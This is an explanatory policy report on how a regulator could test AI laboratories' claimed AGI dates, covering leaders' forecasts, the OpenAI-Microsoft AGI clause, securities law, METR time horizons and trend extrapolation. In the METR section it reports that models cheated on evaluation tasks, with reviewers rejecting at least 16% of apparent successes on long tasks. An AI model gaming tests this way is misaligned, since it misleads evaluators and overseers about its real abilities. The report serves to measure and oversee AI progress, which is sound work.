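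The closest precedent for a regular survey is a NASA project that telephoned more than 20,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004 and asked how often they had recently experienced particular safety problems. News reports said the answers implied at least twice as many bird strikes and near-collisions as other government systems had recorded. The National Research Council later reviewed the project, found problems with the sample and the questions, and advised against using the published data to calculate rates. An AI regulator should therefore test its questions on a few teams first and compare the answers with events it can count.

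NASA also refused at first to release the results, partly because they might hurt public confidence in the airlines. A law creating a similar survey of AI laboratories could require the regulator to give Congress the totals on a fixed date, whatever they were.

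## Whether a claimed date can be tested

A regulator could learn from private interviews with staff what date a laboratory's managers are planning for. Laboratory leaders also name dates in public. An auditor with enough access could check today whether the speaker has defined what will arrive, whether the speaker believes the date, and whether the company's internal records support it. Nobody can know whether the prediction is true until the date comes.

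### What the leaders have predicted

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected human-level AI (AGI) in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In May he had broadly expected AGI around 2030, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

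On 25 November, Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for one that could also match the most exceptional people.

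OpenAI has set milestones for itself. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). He also warned in a post that OpenAI might "totally fail".

At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that in two or three years AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", according to Kanchwala. Two months later Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. According to IFP, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

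| Who | What they expect | By when | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | End of 2027 | 65% |
| OpenAI | A research intern | September 2026 | "Plausible" |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher | March 2028 | "Plausible" |
| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | None |
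| Anthropic | Nobel-level ability in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |

Some of these predictions could come true while others fail. Minimal AGI might be unable to do frontier AI research, since most people can't do it either. An AI that excels at AI research might be poor at teaching a class or negotiating a lease. Legg and Hassabis could both be right, because an AI that matches a typical person in 2027 might not match the best physicists until 2029.

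At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The company has not officially called Astra AGI, but Brockman said he personally thought "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). Seven weeks later, Hassabis said AGI was at least two years away. Much of this disagreement probably comes from their different definitions of AGI.

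### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft once needed a definition of AGI that they could apply to a contract. Their 2019 partnership gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies, so its rights depended on when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't say who would measure this. According to documents that The Information reported in 2024, a later agreement required OpenAI's systems to be capable of generating about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. Accountants could apply that test more easily, but a sufficiently popular chatbot might pass it without being any more intelligent.

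In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object, so a neutral panel made sense. But the panel would act only after a declaration, so it could not have revealed an AGI that OpenAI did not disclose.

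The arrangement for a panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI lasted six months, and the panel had nothing to verify because OpenAI had not declared AGI. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's payments would be capped in total and would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in Microsoft's words. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

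By the Astra launch, the term "AGI" had no contractual effect. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler calls it a marketing term. A year earlier, a formal declaration would have started a dispute between two companies with a great deal of money at stake, and OpenAI would have needed evidence for it.

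A government could revive the panel and improve it by having officials choose the experts and publish the definition. The panel would meet every six months, whether or not a company had declared anything, and would test unreleased models as well as products.

### The physics test

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" for AGI. In Kanchwala's account, a laboratory would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version, in which the AI's knowledge stops at 1901 and the goal is to reach Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity and *E* = *mc*².

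The choice of year matters because an AI trained on Einstein's papers through the end of 1911 would start partway to general relativity. By then he had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He had also calculated that the Sun bends starlight, though he got only half the correct angle.

Nobody could run this test on an existing product, because its training data includes books about relativity. The laboratory would have to train a new model only on text from before 1911, and a single misdated journal or modern preface could give the answer away. Far less text survives from that period than laboratories use to train a modern model, so the new model might fail because it had too little data.

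Grading is easier, because astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Examiners could require a theory that gives this figure without adjusting any number to fit. They should also limit the AI to one final answer, because an examiner who picks the right theory out of a thousand has solved part of the problem for the AI.

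Passing the test would be strong evidence of original scientific thought, but it wouldn't show that the AI had every other human ability. A human-level AI could still fail, since almost no human physicist would have passed either. A laboratory could repeat the test every year, but a failure in 2026 would reveal very little about whether Hassabis is right about 2029.

### OpenAI's first deadline

The target date for the intern has already arrived. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had met the target "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company chose the goal, defined it and then assessed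 its own work.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its compute had grown too.

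Success rates are more relevant, and they generally rose between January and July. But in the latest six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and the target includes tasks several times as long. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output.

None of this contradicts OpenAI, because the definition allows human direction. But the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help. If agents finished one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting them every morning, OpenAI could say that its system can do such tasks, and a sceptic could reply that a human intern with the same record would be dismissed.

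OpenAI says it met a target it defined loosely, and its figures make that plausible, but no outside assessor has publicly confirmed the result. An assessor could check it by randomly drawing 100 two-to-three-day tasks from OpenAI's logs, before looking at the outcomes, and counting how many the agents finished without human intervention. If they finished 50, the true rate would probably be between 40% and 60%.

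OpenAI still has time to define what would count as meeting its March 2028 goal. It now describes the goal as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", which could fall well short of the full automation that IFP mentions. The company could specify which tasks the system must do, how often it must succeed, how much help people may give and who will judge. It would have trouble objecting to this, because it has said that laboratories should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly.

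The written target should also state the assumptions behind it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. A much longer pause, or a law limiting automated research, could make the company miss its date even if its technical forecast was sound.

### What the company's papers would show

An auditor can judge whether leaders believe a date by looking at decisions that would be expensive if the date were wrong. Internal test results then help show whether the belief is reasonable. For OpenAI's 2028 target, the most useful documents would be:

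| Document | What would support the date | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal forecasts | Dated probabilities from before the public announcement | Staff may write what their leaders want to read |
| Budgets | Plans for research compute to grow much faster than payroll | A company may simply expect cheaper chips |
| Hiring plans | Fewer junior researchers and more people to check AI work | People may become more valuable just before full automation |
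| Test results | More success on multi-day tasks, with less human help | Test tasks are tidier than research |

A mismatch between these papers and a public date would not prove that anyone had lied. A chief executive who thinks automation by 2028 is 50% likely should still plan for it not happening by then, perhaps by hiring researchers and signing long office leases. But if every budget assumed that research in 2030 would need the same mix of people and machines as today, the auditor should ask the lab why.

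An old record of a forecast is good evidence that the forecaster was sincere. Legg wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that his expected date for human-level AI was still 2028, so he is very unlikely to have chosen that date to please investors in 2026.

The auditor could also check how well the laboratory's earlier forecasts turned out. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and other laboratories probably make similar ones. If a laboratory had made twenty unrelated forecasts at 70% confidence, about 14 should have come true. Anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable, so with twenty forecasts the auditor could detect severe overconfidence but not mild overconfidence.

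### Reasons to name an early or a late date

An early date can help a laboratory raise money and recruit people who want to be there when AGI arrives. It also gets the laboratory's leaders a hearing in government. Hassabis has a further commercial interest because he heads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻.

A late date makes new rules seem less urgent and attracts less public anger. It may also keep rivals from hurrying. A company whose safety policy imposes extra duties when research speeds up has another reason to be slow to notice the speedup.

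These motives often conflict within the same person. In the interview where he shortened his forecast, Hassabis argued against regulating AI before people understand it, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". A longer forecast would have suited that argument better. OpenAI published its evidence of acceleration the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His call makes the evidence look less like simple advertising, although rules that bind every company can benefit one that is already ahead.

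An auditor could collect what a company told investors, legislators, lenders and its own staff in the same month, and check whether the dates agree. This would be more useful than guessing at the company's motives.

### What securities law requires

American securities law already deals with whether a company believes its forecasts and has grounds for them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over "forward-looking statements". The protection applies if the company labels the forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, and Anthropic is preparing one. Courts may still reject a claim over a forecast in such an offering if the filing contained specific enough warnings.

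In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion in an offering document can mislead investors if the company does not hold that opinion, or if it leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need. If a laboratory wrote that it expected automated research by 2028 while its forecasting team's central estimate was 2032, investors could argue that it should have disclosed the estimate.

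Anthropic was more cautious in its 2026 filing, writing only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold of twice the earlier pace. The word "may" carries some legal risk. In a 2021 case about Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Weeks after Anthropic's filing, METR published an estimate of about twice the earlier pace, with a range wide enough to make Anthropic's wording defensible unless the company's private figures were much clearer.

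The law does little about vague statements, because courts generally treat loose optimism as something no sensible investor relies on. "It's soon" would probably count as loose optimism. A laboratory can also avoid most of the risk by giving no date. But once a date appears in a filing, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask what supports it. The agency normally publishes this correspondence, at least 20 business days after completing its review.

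### How little one miss proves

Suppose one forecaster gives Minimal AGI before 2028 a 65% chance, as Legg does, and another gives it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the optimist had given that outcome a 35% chance and the sceptic had given it 90%. By Bayes' rule, the miss shifts the odds between them by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.35} \approx 2.6$$

Someone who had trusted the two equally would now raise the chance that the sceptic had the sounder view from 50% to about 72%, leaving the optimist with about 28%. If Minimal AGI did arrive in time, the odds would shift in the optimist's favour by a factor of 6.5 (0.65/0.10).

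Three misses of this kind would shift the odds by about 17 to 1 if they were independent. But the leaders' forecasts are far from independent. They rest on much the same evidence, so three of them could fail for a single reason.

Hassabis gave no probability with his forecast of "two to three years", which makes it harder to score. If he is 90% sure, a miss would shift the odds by a factor of 9 towards a sceptic who gave the forecast a 10% chance. If he is only 50% sure, the factor would be 1.8. An official who interviewed him could ask for the probability, and should record it along with the definition of what he is forecasting.

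### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known predictions have a poor record. By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracked and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The one success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five results are too few for a reliable success rate, especially since the site picks the most publicized claims.

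Forecasts of measurable progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own:

- He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.
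- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in November a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Todd found that company leaders were among the few who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this quite well, at least inside his own company. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and its share of Anthropic's code was above 90% by September 2026, 18 months later.

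Todd mostly scored forecasts of test results and revenue, while several of the Ledger's misses concern jobs or intelligence in general. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic growth so far. A date for AGI is a broad prediction, and such predictions have often been too early, though an automated AI researcher is closer to the technical milestones that have arrived sooner than forecast.

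An official could use Todd's rule to get a rough range for OpenAI's next target, an automated researcher by March 2028. Altman announced the target about 29 months before that date. If the work took up to three times as long, as Todd's rule allows, OpenAI would reach the target between March 2028 and early 2033. Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts, so the later end of that range is especially uncertain.

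## Estimating arrival dates from measured progress

An agency can estimate an arrival date without relying on company announcements. It can measure how fast AI systems are improving, choose a level of ability that matters to it, and calculate when the trend would reach that level. The best-known measurement for this purpose is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

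### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures their length. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person takes four hours and another takes nine, the task counts as six hours, the square root of 4 × 9.

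The model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and use other tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

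METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 80% success were roughly one-fifth as long as those at 50%, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. A curve through those two points gives the model a 12% chance of completing a 160-hour task and a 99% horizon of under five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

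A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take people about 16 hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an experienced employee who knew the project would need less time. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

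### The latest readings

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress since 2023 has been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

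In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which included too few long ones. METR (2026) listed 228 tasks, of which 31 were long, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Cheating was also a bigger problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes.

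METR published a new version on 20 November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

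Outside statisticians have checked the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

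One tenfold increase in task length may also be harder to achieve than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. An agency should therefore give little weight to how quickly models progressed from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks.

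### From a trend to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time to any target is

$$\text{time to target} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

Suppose the target is a 2,000-hour task, about a year's work for one person, and the current horizon is 16 hours. The horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. That would take 49 months if it doubles every seven months, or 28 months if it doubles every four. The task has to be a single connected project, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks.

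The estimates also depend on the starting date, which the table sets at 1 April 2026. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and at METR's fitted pace the best models would have passed 16 hours around the end of March.

| Target | Doublings | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
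| One work-month, 80% success | 5.7 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One work-year, 80% success | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |

These dates span more than four years, although they all use the same measurements. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds 2.3 doublings, or nine to 16 months. Misestimating the present horizon by a factor of 2.3 would move a date by only five to eight months. For distant targets, the agency should therefore focus on estimating the doubling time accurately.

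Choosing the target takes more judgement than doing the arithmetic. A company might get most of the benefit of automated research from agents that reliably finish one-week projects and hand them to people. But it might also need agents that can choose good projects, and task length does not measure that ability.

### METR's model for 2032

Another approach estimates directly how much AI research AI can do. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) gives the median date for AI automating more than 99% of AI research tasks as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

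The model relates the automated share of tasks, *f*, to effective compute, here compute (*C*) times software efficiency (*S*):

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^v}$$

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further gains turn into automation. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour when AI does half of them, and a hundred times as much when AI does 99%. But because research also needs compute, that hundredfold increase makes research only about 2.6 times as productive, using values from the middle of Kwa's ranges.

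In a rough calculation with a mid-range value of *v*, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 490,000 times as much effective compute. In the model, software efficiency initially rises fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate the increase takes about five years, so a laboratory that had automated half its research in January 2026 would reach 99% in early 2031. Kwa's simulations tend to finish later because they start with only 25% to 50% of tasks automated, improvements get harder to find, and compute growth slows after 2029.

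The date depends heavily on *v*. In the same rough calculation, the fastest value in Kwa's range gives late 2028 and the slowest gives mid-2033. Kwa calls his parameters educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the work. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

Several of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious: AI never automates all of the research, automated tasks can't make up for slow human ones, and capabilities can't grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it.

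There is no confirmed revision of the 2032 date. Kwa has since written about what Anthropic's figures on merged code imply, but he says the conclusions are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. His February inputs seem outdated now that METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If effective compute grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 169-fold a year, the rough calculation would give mid-2028 instead of early 2031. That assumption is very uncertain because METR's estimate concerned test scores and only one company.

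### Why the indicators disagreed in 2026

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Older kinds of model had improved by six points a year.

In August, as IFP noted, this index showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own version put its Mythos models on a higher trend. These findings conflict less than they seem to. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found that three of four measures sped up two- to threefold when reasoning models arrived, so "no recent speed-up" meant none since 2024. The data behind Epoch AI's trend line also include no Mythos model.

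Anthropic's evidence of acceleration depended heavily on the breakpoint, the point where the new trend began. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3 times and reports that Anthropic credited human research for the acceleration. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it said was only about one point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

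That pattern could mean a single jump. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points would bring every later date forward by about five months. Doubling the rate would halve the remaining wait, which is a much larger change for a target several years away. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fitted the data quite well. If that is right, the agency should count the jump once and use the smaller ratio, 1.63, to project later progress.

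Newer scores have weakened the August finding. From 23 April to the end of August, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose only from 161.7 to 162.5, falling behind the trend line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The old trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that range.

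Bogaart and colleagues call the Fable score "just one data point". Epoch AI changed its scoring method around this time, but the change moved recent models' scores by only about one point on average. An official who wrote an estimate in late August would have seen four months of near-stagnation, while one who measured from June to November would have found progress at twice the usual rate. Neither period is long enough to establish a doubling time.

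### What could break the trend

Saturated tests can make progress look slower than it is, and their wide confidence intervals hide differences between models. Progress can also look faster than it is if a company trains its models heavily on the kinds of task in the tests.

Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. It found no acceleration on its fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that this measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

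Results from real work support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

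A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. Even if the gap stayed constant, AI would reach a given horizon on real research 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark if horizons double every four months, and 35 months after if they double every seven. Most of the statistical disputes over METR's graph could not change the estimated date by this much.

Slower growth in compute could also slow progress. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the recent pace will fall once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once, and after that it can expand reinforcement learning only about as fast as its total compute.

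AI that speeds up its own development would bring the arrival date forward. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings would then take 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant rate. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, all seven would take 38 months. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter for this change in doubling time, and Kwa found that changing it could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

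Forecasters have revised such models in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the same group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By contrast, Mowshowitz took METR's November findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Epoch AI found that several kinds of faster-than-linear growth fitted past data about equally well, so forecasters can't yet use that data to choose between these curves.

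### What an official estimate should contain

An agency should first define the event so that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened. For example, the event might be AI agents at a leading American laboratory completing 80% of a random sample of month-long research projects without human help. The agency should then publish several probabilities instead of one date.

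The table above gives February 2028 to July 2029 for month-long benchmark tasks at that success rate. Assuming a constant 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and real work moves the range to November 2029 to July 2032. An agency that also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, a compute shortage and its own mistakes might publish a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2035. Other analysts could reasonably choose different numbers, but they would be able to see which assumption they disagreed with.

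The estimate should also name in advance the signs that would change it. These thresholds are examples:

| Sign | Would bring the date forward | Would push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on the new, longer tasks | Doubles in under 3.4 months | Takes more than 5.2 months to double |
| Epoch AI's index | Next two record scores are above the 90% range | No new record for six months |
| New AI computing capacity | Grows more than threefold in a year | Grows less than twofold |
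| Month-long projects finished without help | Share doubles in six months | Share doesn't rise for a year |

Cotra's forecast shows why an agency needs to revisit its estimates often. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Readers could see how far off she was because she had published numbers and a range.

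Waiting until 2030 to learn whether a forecast was any good would be useless. The agency should also forecast things that it can check within six months, such as the next record score on Epoch AI's index, and grade itself with a Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability of event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Ten such forecasts every six months would give the agency 60 results in three years. Bad scores on these short-term forecasts would be a strong reason to distrust the 2030 estimate, though good scores wouldn't prove it right.

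Governments already express forecasts as probabilities and check their accuracy in other fields. Since 1996, the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show the probability of different outcomes. British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's economic forecasts, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. American intelligence analysts have a common scale on which "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. An AI agency could copy all three practices, and should keep its old estimates online beside the new ones.

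### What access to unreleased models would add

METR's public record covers only released models, and in August it still had no horizon for several of them, including Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. An official who could test unreleased models would have a more current starting point. If a lab's staff had been using a model for four months before its release, every date in the table that depended on that release would move four months earlier.

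Access to internal models would also improve the estimate of the doubling time. Epoch AI's index was flat in the summer and rose steeply in the autumn, which may partly reflect when companies chose to release models. An official could check this against the dates when the models were first used internally. Internal models would also add points to the trend, although several checkpoints of the same model shouldn't count as independent evidence.

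An agency would gain most from seeing how the models perform on the laboratory's own research. Naam's comparison implies a correction of 20 to 35 months, but it relies on figures that OpenAI and Google define for themselves. An agency with access could sample projects in the same way at every laboratory, count how many the agents finished without help, and repeat this every quarter. After a year it would have its own trend for the work it was trying to forecast, and would no longer need to guess how benchmark hours convert into research.
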